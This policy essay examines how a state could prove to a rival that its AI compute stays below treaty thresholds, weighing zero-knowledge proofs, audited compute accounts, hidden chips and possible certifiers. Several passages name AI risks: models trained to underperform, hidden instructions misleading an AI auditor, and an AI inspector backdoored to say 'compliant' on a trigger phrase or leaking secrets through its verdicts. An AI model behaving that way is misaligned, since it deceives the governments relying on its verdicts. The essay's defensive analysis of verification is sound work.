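Disks take much longer to fill. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks could take more than a day. Amodo is considering filling the disks in parallel, wiping only part of each system at a time, or designing data centres that keep the disks separate from the chips.

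Amodo has also run the basic method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory. The remaining memory held the operating system. On large machines, Amodo expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped, about a thousandth of the space that a trillion-weight model needs. But State A could move data between machines unless inspectors wiped them all at once or cut them off from each other. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches, or how long the rival's questions would take.

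### Proving the work instead of repeating it

The most uncomfortable part of Cankaya's design is the sealed room, where the rival's computers handle State A's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could replace it. State A would take a sampled record, compute a proof that the declared model had produced the recorded answer, and send the rival only the proof, which the rival could check on its own computers at home.

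Formally, both sides agree on a computation C. State A has some private data w, such as the model's weights, and proves that it knows a w for which:

C(x, w) = y

The rival sees x (perhaps hashes of the traffic) and y (perhaps a verdict of "compliant"), but learns nothing about w beyond what x and y imply. With standard methods, however, C reveals the model's architecture, which State A may want to keep secret.

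Proving a training run used to seem impractical because of the computing required. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate in 2025 that a proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, all of State A's chips would need about 4,000 years to prove a run of 10^25 FLOP, which is one hundredth of the threshold. Sampling reduces the computing needed, because State A has to prove only the records that its rival picks.

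Cankaya calculates how much assurance zkLLM could provide. The system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, so one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. In a data centre with 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day, 100 chips working only on proofs would produce about 11,000 a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the rival could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules, even though State A had proved only one in 1.6 million. If the computing time per proof keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests, a model 100 times larger would need 1,000 chips for the same assurance, but nobody has shown that the trend holds for models that large.

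State A could also use a proof to certify a test score. It would commit to its model, receive the 200 research tasks, and prove which band the model's score fell into. South and colleagues built a system that produces such proofs, but only for models of up to about 250,000 weights. zkLLM can handle much larger models. If each task took a million tokens, and State A could prove them in blocks of 2,048 tokens, the proof for a 13-billion-weight model would take about two and a half years on one A100, or about a day on 1,000 of them.

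With a proof, unlike an enclave test, State A has to run the model itself, so it sees the tasks. The test-maker could withhold the tasks until State A had committed to its weights, but could not use them again. Neither a proof nor an enclave test would show whether State A had trained the model to underperform.

Proving a training step is harder than proving a model's answer, because the step also adjusts the weights. The published systems are far from frontier scale. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model, and that step trains only a small set of added weights. A frontier run has millions of steps, adjusts all the weights and spreads the work over thousands of chips.

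These systems also do not prove exactly what the chips did. They work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals, so each proof covers a slightly different calculation. The difference hardly affects a model's answers, but even a tiny mismatch is a problem if the rival wants to confirm that a particular sequence of operations produced a particular set of weights.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to avoid both the heavy computation and the mismatch in arithmetic. State A would first commit to the model's architecture, training data and starting weights. During training, its chips would hash selected intermediate results at every step, while taps recorded the messages between machines. When an auditor challenged a step, State A would rerun it on its own chips from saved weights and prove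 that the results matched the stored hashes and recorded messages. The proof would check a random selection of the operations, using the chips' own arithmetic.

State A could also use the proposal to produce its certificate almost directly. It could prove throughout a run that the total compute so far was below 10^27 FLOP, without revealing anything else about the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe enforcing compute thresholds as the immediate use.

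They estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working demonstration is about 36 months away. The cost estimate leaves out producing the proofs. Most of the extra cost comes from making the chips' results exactly repeatable, which added 1.6–8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. For a model with 405 billion weights, saving the weights for 100 steps would take 81 terabytes of storage, which is modest for a large cluster.

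Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems. Their design also does not yet cover models that use only part of their network for each token, reinforcement learning after the main training, or training across several data centres. Developers increasingly rely on the first two for their best models, so even a successful demonstration would cover only part of what the rival fears.

### Data that nobody committed to

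A valid proof can also mislead. Suppose State A commits to the records of twelve training runs and proves that each used less than 10^27 FLOP. If it also carried out a thirteenth run and never committed to the records, the proof would still be valid because it covers only the twelve, and no improvement in the mathematics could change this.

If State A made all the commitments itself, it could even invent the twelve runs, backing them with consistent records while it used the chips for something else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore include taps, so that State A's account has to match traffic recorded by a device that the auditor controls. They prefer a physical tap that the auditor owns to a network card that signs its own reports, because a capable adversary might tamper with the card's software or supply chain.

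The guarantee covers only traffic that passes through the taps, which excludes traffic between chips in the same server and any building without taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly leaves undeclared computers out of its scope. This system would therefore miss State A's 79,000 hidden chips, as an enclave would.

### Is a total enough?

State A wants to certify a single total. Cankaya thinks totals, including a model's training FLOP and the split between training and running models, are not enough to rule out covert AI development or use. Cankaya has in mind much broader rules, under which governments might allow only approved models, ban uses such as covert influence campaigns, or require models to reason in text that people can read. To check such rules, inspectors need evidence that identifies each piece of work.

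Cankaya argues for this view only briefly and asks readers whether capturing evidence of every piece of work is "trying too much". The case is strong when the concern is covert use, because a state that secretly uses an approved model for cyberattacks adds nothing to its training total, so no certificate about that total could expose it.

Checking rules about use is also harder than adding up FLOP, because recognising a banned use takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI models could make that judgement inside the sealed room. In one protocol that the paper cites, an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". But hidden instructions in the files might mislead the auditor, and State A would choose what went into many of those files.

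The objection applies more to coarse evidence than to a coarse certificate. In Cankaya's design, detailed records stay in State A's building and only a short verdict leaves. State A could collect the same records and release only "no run above 10^27". It would need many of those records anyway, because the reliability of a total depends on the list of jobs used to calculate it.

How much detail the rival needs depends on what it fears. Suppose State A hides 0.1% of its computing, the equivalent of 100 chips. In a year, these could perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one eight-hundredth of the threshold, so the certified total would still be accurate enough for practical purposes. A total backed by modest sampling may therefore be enough if the rival mainly fears one enormous training run. But the same 100 chips, running a finished model at 2,000 tokens per second each, could produce about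 17 billion tokens a day, which is a lot of secret AI research. A rival that fears the "intelligence recursion" Hendrycks and Khoja describe would need more detail, because Cankaya is right that a total would miss it.

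## Audited accounts of how compute is divided

State A could also show its rival how it divides its computing among broad purposes. This would reveal more than a single total without describing any individual job. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such accounts for leading AI companies, which would slow down by moving computers from AI research to other work, with an independent auditor confirming the change. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify today or in the near future.

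### From job logs to percentages

The company first records every workload in a database and measures it in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). For a research job, the entry gives the owner, the type of GPU, the time, and the code and datasets. It also links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started, so an auditor can follow a chain of work that no human launched directly. For inference (running a finished model), the entry gives the user's account or key, the model and the number of tokens. For customers' requests, it also shows whether the results later feed into training. The company also keeps the transcript, unless the customer has a "zero data retention" agreement.

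Next, the company converts all the chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on an H100. Otherwise, growth in computing power might not show up in the accounts. If State A replaced half of its 100,000 chips with chips twice as fast, its chip-hours would stay the same while its computing power rose by 50%.

AI classifiers and human staff then decide which workloads count as "capabilities" work. The category covers anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments with algorithms and data, data generation, training, and any internal inference that supports these. Dean and Larsen say they have no precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can make much progress with the compute that falls outside the category.

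That is a demanding condition. An earlier AI Futures Project proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, predicted that regulators would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most projects mix the two and the company knows more about them than the regulator. It suggested making companies publish the code and results of their safety work, so that any advance hidden there would also help their competitors. State A could hardly accept this, because any such advance would then help the state it fears.

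Finally, the company estimates how much hardware was idle, including spares, broken machines and racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented shares. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) set them beside a second example, in which the company has slowed down:

| Use of compute | Without slowdown | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
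| Serving customers, with results that feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other requests | 19% | 51% |
| Models that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the share that matters most, 66% in one case and 20% in the other. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

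### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

To check the percentages, the auditor needs the database, which shows who ran what, on which chips and with which code. The public receives a report, perhaps every two weeks, that contains no addresses, network diagrams or names of staff. Besides the percentages, the report explains the method, gives the conversion ratios between chips, estimates the error and lists discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that are not capabilities research.

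Several of these items could help an attacker. The conversion ratios show which chips the company uses, and so which suppliers to put pressure on. An unresolved discrepancy may point to a part of the company where the logging is poor and an intruder might go unnoticed. The idle share could be the most useful, because a rival that had secretly damaged State A's machines could check in the next report whether the sabotage had worked. The rival might also infer from a sudden rise in capabilities research that a large training run had begun, which is when sabotage would do State A the most harm.

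State A could avoid most of this by reporting once or twice a year and showing the ratios, discrepancies and project descriptions only to the certifier. The method would still work. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) treats public disclosure as desirable but less necessary than the audit.

### The 6% error and the loopholes

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure assumes that the cheater is a company. It is also a forecast about a proposed system, so State A's rival should treat it as a target for auditors to meet.

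Lifland says the auditor must confirm both that the visible compute did what the company says and that the company has no other compute. Cheating can defeat either check. Dean and Larsen list seven attacks, and their diagram places five of them at the logging stage, before a workload has a correct entry in the database. In the other two, which occur later, the company either has capabilities work done on someone else's computers or classifies capabilities work as something else.

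They worry most about these last two because both can happen without an outright lie. Staff who know the company wants a low figure may give every doubtful project whichever label lowers it. Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly that the company does neither, so that a company that did either would at least be making a false statement.

*How to pace the US frontier* gives examples of outside help an AI company could use. Another firm could generate training data for it, or run the practice attempts from which its model learns and send back the graded results. The company could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and that auditors get the same access as a privileged employee to check this.

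### When the reader is a hostile state

Dean and Larsen want companies to report through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million, and then move to financial disclosures, where executives face real liability. Neither would restrain a government that controls its own courts. The penalty for State A would have to come from its rival or from an agreement between them.

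State A also has ways to cheat that a company lacks. It can order a power company to alter its records, create a new firm outside the audit's scope, or imprison an engineer who talks to the auditor. If the auditor is a private firm licensed in State A, the state may have influence over it too. An error that is 6% for companies might be much larger for a government.

A national account would also have to cover military and government computers, and any chips that State A rents abroad, since renting them would otherwise be the simplest way to get outside help. The auditor would need to look closely at who the customers are. In the slowed-down example, 51% of the compute serves customers, and a state laboratory doing AI research could be one of them. If that laboratory had a zero data retention agreement, the auditor could not read its requests.

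National accounts do have one advantage for State A, because adding up the figures of all its companies could hide which one is the most advanced and therefore the best target.

### An upper bound for State A

Percentages alone say nothing about distance from 10^27 FLOP. To get a bound, the certifier also needs the total number of chip-hours:

F ≤ H × r × (s + e)

F is the most compute State A could have put into a single training run, H is its total chip-hours, and r is the number of operations a chip performs in an hour. The share that could have gone to training is s, and the error in that share is e.

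State A's 100,000 chips provide 8.76 × 10^8 chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, for a total of 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP a year. The table applies the two sets of example shares to this total and treats the 6% error as six percentage points of all compute.

| What the certifier counts as possible training | Without slowdown | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| The capabilities share | 66%, or 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 20%, or 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
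| The same plus 6 points of error | 72%, or 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 26%, or 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The same plus idle chips | 79%, or just under 10^27 FLOP | 33%, or 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The error raises the bound by 9% without the slowdown and by 30% with it, because six percentage points are a larger fraction of a smaller share. With the slowdown, State A still has a comfortable margin. It would need about four years to reach the threshold at the published share, or about three with the error.

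Without the slowdown, State A passes only narrowly, and the result depends on whether the auditor can confirm that chips declared idle were idle. That may be possible without trusting the logs, since *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports an experiment in which the current drawn by a GPU distinguished training from declared idling and inference. Utilisation matters even more, because if State A's engineers could achieve 50%, the 66% share would already allow 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP. The certifier should therefore use the highest utilisation that a skilled team could reach, whatever State A reports.

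The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it treats all capabilities work as one run, when much of it may be thousands of small experiments. It therefore can't be used to estimate the size of State A's largest model, but it does make it pointless to cheat by splitting up a run. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, studies developers who split or modify their workloads to stay below a regulatory limit. If State A divided a run into twenty jobs, all twenty would still count towards the bound, and the two governments would not need to agree on what a single run is. They would have to add the yearly figures together, though, since a run that began last year may still be going.

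### Chips that are not in the accounts

Undeclared chips make H too low. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 79,300 of State A's chips for a year. If hidden and declared chips can work together, the number of hidden chips needed to make the claim false depends on the audited share. If 66% of the declared chips may be training, 13,300 hidden chips are enough, or 7,300 with the 6% error. In the slowed-down example, it would take 59,300, or 53,300 with the error. A low capabilities share therefore protects the certificate against hidden chips as well as audit errors.

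Scher and Thiergart think it may be quite feasible for a state to hide clusters of about 5,000 chips, each cluster using roughly 6 megawatts. They conclude that inspectors should track chips rather than look only for buildings. In the example without a slowdown, two such clusters would invalidate the claim once the audit error is included. In the other example, State A would need eleven.

State A can hide only chips that somebody made and it obtained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have inspectors collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, on the grounds that even classified programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels. If the records show 115,000 chips sold to buyers in State A, and it declares 100,000 and proves that it scrapped 5,000, at most 10,000 of those chips are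 missing. In the example without a slowdown, the claim holds despite that gap if the audited shares are exact, but not if they could be wrong by six percentage points.

Smuggling weakens this method. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China despite American export controls, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A manufacturer's records would list many of these chips under another country. To include them, the certifier would have to account for chips worldwide and treat any it could not find as possibly State A's. If State A made its own chips, inspectors would also need to monitor the factories.

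Outsiders already make rough estimates of national totals. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China. This suggests State A would lose little secrecy by giving its rival a rounded total. But a rough estimate could easily miss 7,300 chips.

Inspectors can look for the missing chips in other ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests questioning the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment and checking building designs for hidden rooms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also suggests using electricity data, which governments can share more readily than other intelligence. Electricity data works best for finding large sites, since a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city.

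State A might respond by spreading a training run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes surprise inspections of suspected sites, because evidence at one could link it to the others and expose the whole operation. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, but this judgment depends on the run needing AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that methods focused on AI chips would no longer be enough if training across thousands of consumer devices became highly effective.

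### Better algorithms

Even a perfect count of operations would become less useful as algorithms improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this improvement both as the fall in the compute needed for a given capability and as the rise in capability for a given amount of compute. The first measure shows how quickly a threshold goes out of date.

Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves about threefold each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a lower total gain of about 3,360 times, compared with the 22,000 times over a decade found in the earlier work. Spread over ten years, these gains come to about 2.3 and 2.7 times a year. Even at the lower rate, a threshold loses more than half its value in a year.

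*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also finds that the gains were very uneven. The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, accounts for 72% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 350. The gains also depend on scale, and for tiny models trained with 10^16 FLOP they may have been only twentyfold over the decade. A rival therefore cannot rely on a smooth yearly adjustment. Another change as large as the transformer could make a threshold obsolete within months, and small experiments might not show how much it would help a large run.

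Suppose that efficiency triples every year and the two governments lower the threshold to match. After one year the threshold is 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which 26,400 of State A's chips could reach in a year. In the slowed-down example, the audited share plus the error already accounts for 26,000 chips, so the claim would fail if State A had more than about 400 hidden chips, compared with 53,300 a year earlier. If the governments leave the threshold at 10^27 FLOP instead, the certificate remains easy to issue, but after a year a run just below the limit could produce a model as capable as one that used 3 × 10^27 FLOP when they signed.

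Growth in hardware makes this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. If State A's chip stock grew that fast while its capabilities share stayed at 20%, its annual capabilities compute would pass 10^27 FLOP within about ten months, even with no improvement in algorithms. A promise about how compute is divided therefore has to include a limit on total compute.

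Accounts of this kind have an advantage over a limit on single runs because they also cover the experiments that produce better algorithms. Lifland argues that delaying only the training runs would let unused software improvements pile up, and that progress could then come in a sudden burst once large runs resumed. A state with no large runs could be accumulating such improvements. A low share of compute used for capabilities would show that it was doing less of the research that produces them, although researchers may get more out of each experiment as AI takes over more of their work.

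State A's training compute does not capture all of its progress. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get around a training compute threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing one model to train another, expanding a smaller model, and spending more compute when the model runs. State A could download an open model that a foreign company had trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and build on it. Its accounts would include only the compute it added, so the certifier would also have to count the compute used to train any model that State A started from.

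## Who could act as the certifier

State A's accounts need an auditor, a neutral data centre needs a host, and Cankaya's sealed room needs a third party to supply some of its computers. Whoever does these jobs must be independent of both states, technically competent and able to keep secrets. The rival must also believe the result, which is a separate requirement because it might assume that State A has bribed even an honest and capable certifier.

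### The rival's own inspectors, or an international body

In past arms control between two states, the certifier was usually the rival state. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give this example in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which analyses a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and distinguishes between states that inspect each other ("party-on-party" inspection), new organisations set up by the treaty, and existing organisations that take on the work.

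Bilateral treaties had the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and used an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can manage mutual inspection, but a large group would struggle to coordinate hundreds of such arrangements. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

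The percentages seem to count mechanisms rather than treaties, since no fraction of 33 or fewer treaties comes to 4.9% (the smallest match is 2 out of 41). A treaty with many kinds of inspection would therefore count several times. The analysis was also produced at a two-day research event in April 2026, and it shows which mechanisms governments chose without measuring how well they worked. But the gap is large, and it is bad news for State A, whose problem is bilateral, because an international certifier between two rivals would have little precedent. The Trilateral Initiative would have set a precedent, but it never came into operation.

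The rival's own inspectors would be competent, and their government would believe them. They fail the other two tests because they work for the likely attacker. This mattered less at Votkinsk, where inspectors could learn what they needed by watching a gate. State A could similarly let inspectors count the chips entering and leaving a known data centre, but they couldn't tell from the gate what the chips were computing.

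An international body would be more independent, though the IAEA cannot keep its list of sites from its own Board, and UNSCOM let governments share in its work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation rather than giving AI to the IAEA. They would model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors. The new body would continuously monitor data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly would automatically trigger a site inspection, because states have tended not to demand one when a great power protected the suspect. State A might welcome this because a visit would no longer amount to an accusation, but it would also have to accept visits caused only by a faulty meter.

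Recruitment would be hard. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to the same analysis, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, and it already loses expertise as a result. A similar limit for AI inspectors would send people who had seen State A's records into the job market. The ban on later AI work that Harack and colleagues suggest would keep them from taking AI jobs, but it would make the inspector's job even less attractive.

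Bans on concealment in the old bilateral treaties are another obstacle for State A. All seven such bans in the database are in bilateral treaties, as are all ten clauses that protect satellites and other national surveillance from interference. A rival that asked for such a ban would be asking State A to give up hidden containers and much of the secrecy that the certificate is supposed to protect. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) goes further, because its international technical body would pass what it learns to the United States and China. That suits two governments that want to see everything, but it is close to the opposite of a coarse certificate.

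### A neutral or middle state

A single country might be able to act as the certifier with fewer people and governments involved. *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the case for Australia. A country with leading AI companies might treat them leniently or use inspections to copy a rival's methods. Australia has no such companies, so it has nobody to favour and little use for stolen secrets.

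Australia also has experience with arms control. In 1996, the talks on the nuclear test ban treaty required consensus, so one state could block the treaty indefinitely. Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly. It now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring stations, the third most of any country, and has an office that handles its nuclear and chemical obligations. Its 160 data centres could be used to test methods such as power monitoring.

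Australia is an American ally, and the Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington are therefore unlikely to see it as equally neutral. Australia's history also weakens its claim to neutrality, because it was one of the four governments that debriefed UN inspectors from Iraq at Gateway. Its young AI Safety Institute has an agreement with Anthropic for joint safety evaluations, which is useful experience but gives a Chinese official another reason for doubt. The Lowy Institute asks only for a contributing role in a multilateral body, which is a more realistic aim.

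A more neutral country would still face the second difficulty. A state without a frontier AI industry is independent partly because few of its people have trained a frontier model. Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years and no mandate for verification, and the office with verification experience covers only nuclear and chemical matters. A small country also has to trade with both powers, and either could put pressure on it.

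The two sides could each nominate a friendly state, rather than agree on a single neutral one, and require both to sign the certificate. The rival would then believe a result favourable to State A, because its own nominee had signed it. But that nominee would have seen State A's evidence, and State A would have to assume that the rival had seen it too.

### Private auditors

Private firms can pay market salaries, so they may be the most competent candidates. Some will soon have experience of auditing frontier AI. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but nobody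 announced a way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Each signatory is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by the end of January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish.

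A foreign rival would learn little from these audits, because they address a different question. The rival fears a malfunction less than it fears an American company succeeding in building a model that reliably does AI research without human help. Such a model would be working as its designers intended.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and a short calculation shows how much suspicion of the auditor can cost. Let q be the rival's initial estimate of the chance that State A has passed the threshold, and d the chance that an honest audit would detect this. Let s be the chance, in the rival's opinion, that the firm would clear State A whatever it found. If State A has passed the threshold, it still gets a clean report with probability:

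m = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

Suppose that State A always gets a clean report if it has stayed below the threshold. After seeing one, the rival should put the chance that State A has passed the threshold at:

qm ÷ (qm + 1 − q)

With q at 20% and d at 90%, a report from a firm that the rival is sure State A doesn't control lowers the rival's estimate to 2.4%. If the rival sees a 30% chance that State A controls the firm, the same report lowers it only to 8.5%. Hiring better auditors to raise d to 99% would lower it only a little further, to 7.1%. State A would gain far more by convincing the rival that the firm is independent.

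The rival could pick the firm from an agreed list, a joint fund could pay the fees, or a firm from each country could do the audit together. Both governments could also accredit the firms. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists accredited third-party auditors as one of three possible verifiers for exported AI chips, alongside exporters and the US agency that enforces export controls. It adds that its methods could help to monitor future international agreements. But accreditation by Washington alone would not convince Beijing, and changing who pays the auditor would not protect an auditor who lives in State A from State A's police.

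A rival would therefore be unlikely to accept a company's own auditor as the certifier. The audits could still produce records that a more credible certifier could check later.

### An AI that answers with one bit

Because people can leak what they remember, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using AI systems as inspectors, an idea it calls "speculative but increasingly plausible". The AI would analyse a project's code and commands on site, then issue either a report without confidential details or a simple verdict, which would ideally reveal only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models. An AI inspector could also read far more of State A's records than any team of people.

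The paper's brief account does not specify who would train the inspector. If State A trained it, the rival would expect the inspector to approve everything. If the rival trained it, State A would worry that the inspector would report a violation whenever the rival wanted an excuse to attack, or covertly send the rival information through a series of verdicts. A third party would face the same suspicions as any other neutral body and would need to be able to build a very capable model.

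An AI inspector is even harder to check. Whoever trained the model could have taught it to answer "compliant" whenever a certain phrase appears in a log, and engineers may not be able to find such a fault among the model's billions of parameters. Choosing a copy at random, which helps with warhead instruments, offers no protection here because all copies of a model are identical.

Even an honestly trained inspector could be fooled, because State A would want to examine it before letting it into a data centre and could practise on a copy. If only one disguise in 10,000 worked, State A could try a million in private, find about 100 that did, and use only those. The rival could retrain the inspector in secret after State A's examination, but then State A would no longer know what it was letting in. The same problem underlies the warhead laboratories' old dispute about who handles the machine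 last.

The two sides could avoid part of the problem by using the AI only to search, not to judge. The rival would supply the AI, which would run on sealed computers in State A's building and flag records that looked suspicious. A simple program, or assessors whom both sides accepted, would then check those records and issue the verdict, so neither government would have to rely on the AI's judgment that a violation had occurred. A result of "nothing found" would still depend on how well the AI had searched, but the rival would have trained it and would have a strong incentive to make it search thoroughly.

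### Several checks in place of one certifier

None of the candidates passes all four tests:

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Secrecy | Would the rival believe a clean result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's inspectors | None | High | Very poor | Yes |
| International body | Depends on who lends staff and money | Hard to recruit for | Strict rules, but many people with access | Probably |
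| Middle state such as Australia | No AI industry to favour, but an ally of one side | Limited so far | Depends on its intelligence ties | Not if it is State A's ally |
| Private auditor | Weak while the client pays | Potentially high | Fair, since its business depends on it | Unlikely |
| AI inspector | Depends on who trains it | Untested | Potentially the best | Only if the rival trained or examined it |

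The certifiers that the rival would trust most are mostly those that State A would be least willing to let in. One option is to let no single party decide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so the others serve as backups.

The first layer is a set of security features inside AI chips that would log what the chips do. Two more use separate devices: network taps between the chips, and sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Different parties could run different layers. A whistleblower's report could contradict the logs of a rigged chip, and the chip's manufacturer would have no influence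 over the whistleblower.

Baker and colleagues based this on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and found plausible ways to deal with every difficulty they identified. They also say that states could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their value depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs, how loyal those accomplices are, and how well they lie. A whistleblower in State A would also need protection from State A.

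Several weak checks can add up to a strong one, but the two sides have to agree on what counts as an alarm. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that the layers are fully independent:

| Layers that must raise an alarm | Chance that a violation escapes | Chance of accusing a compliant state |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1.6% | 26% |
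| At least two | 11% | 3.3% |
| At least three | 34% | 0.2% |

If a single alarm is enough for an accusation, State A will rarely get away with cheating, but it has about a one in four chance of being falsely accused at every review. That could destroy an agreement meant to prevent an attack. Requiring two alarms looks better, and a single alarm could prompt a closer look.

In practice, the layers would not be fully independent. Taps and sensors may both send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis, and a government that can frighten staff away from a whistleblower program can also coach them for interviews. If the chips count as one independent check, the two kinds of device as a second, and the three methods that rely on people as a third, a violation has a 12.5% chance of escaping even when one alarm is enough to catch it.

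Someone must also combine the results. The rival could do this itself, which removes the need for a single certifier but lets it give its own intelligence whatever weight it likes. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find national intelligence harder to verify than the other layers. A government could invent a pretext by claiming secret evidence of a violation and refusing to show it. An agreement could address this by treating an intelligence report only as grounds for an inspection.

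### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have not agreed on a certifier, and their public announcements concern much simpler measures. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after a September summit, the White House promised a dialogue on AI that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for a line for reporting incidents.

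On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda of preventing misunderstandings and sharing ways to test models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen the following week. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Bessent described no means for either side to check that promise. In the same week the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

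Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the US nor the Chinese government has an institution that can both evaluate frontier models and speak with authority. In the United States, most of the expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot control the release of a model and tests models only under voluntary agreements. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because of an earlier job at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. China has many ministries and agencies with an interest in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate models.

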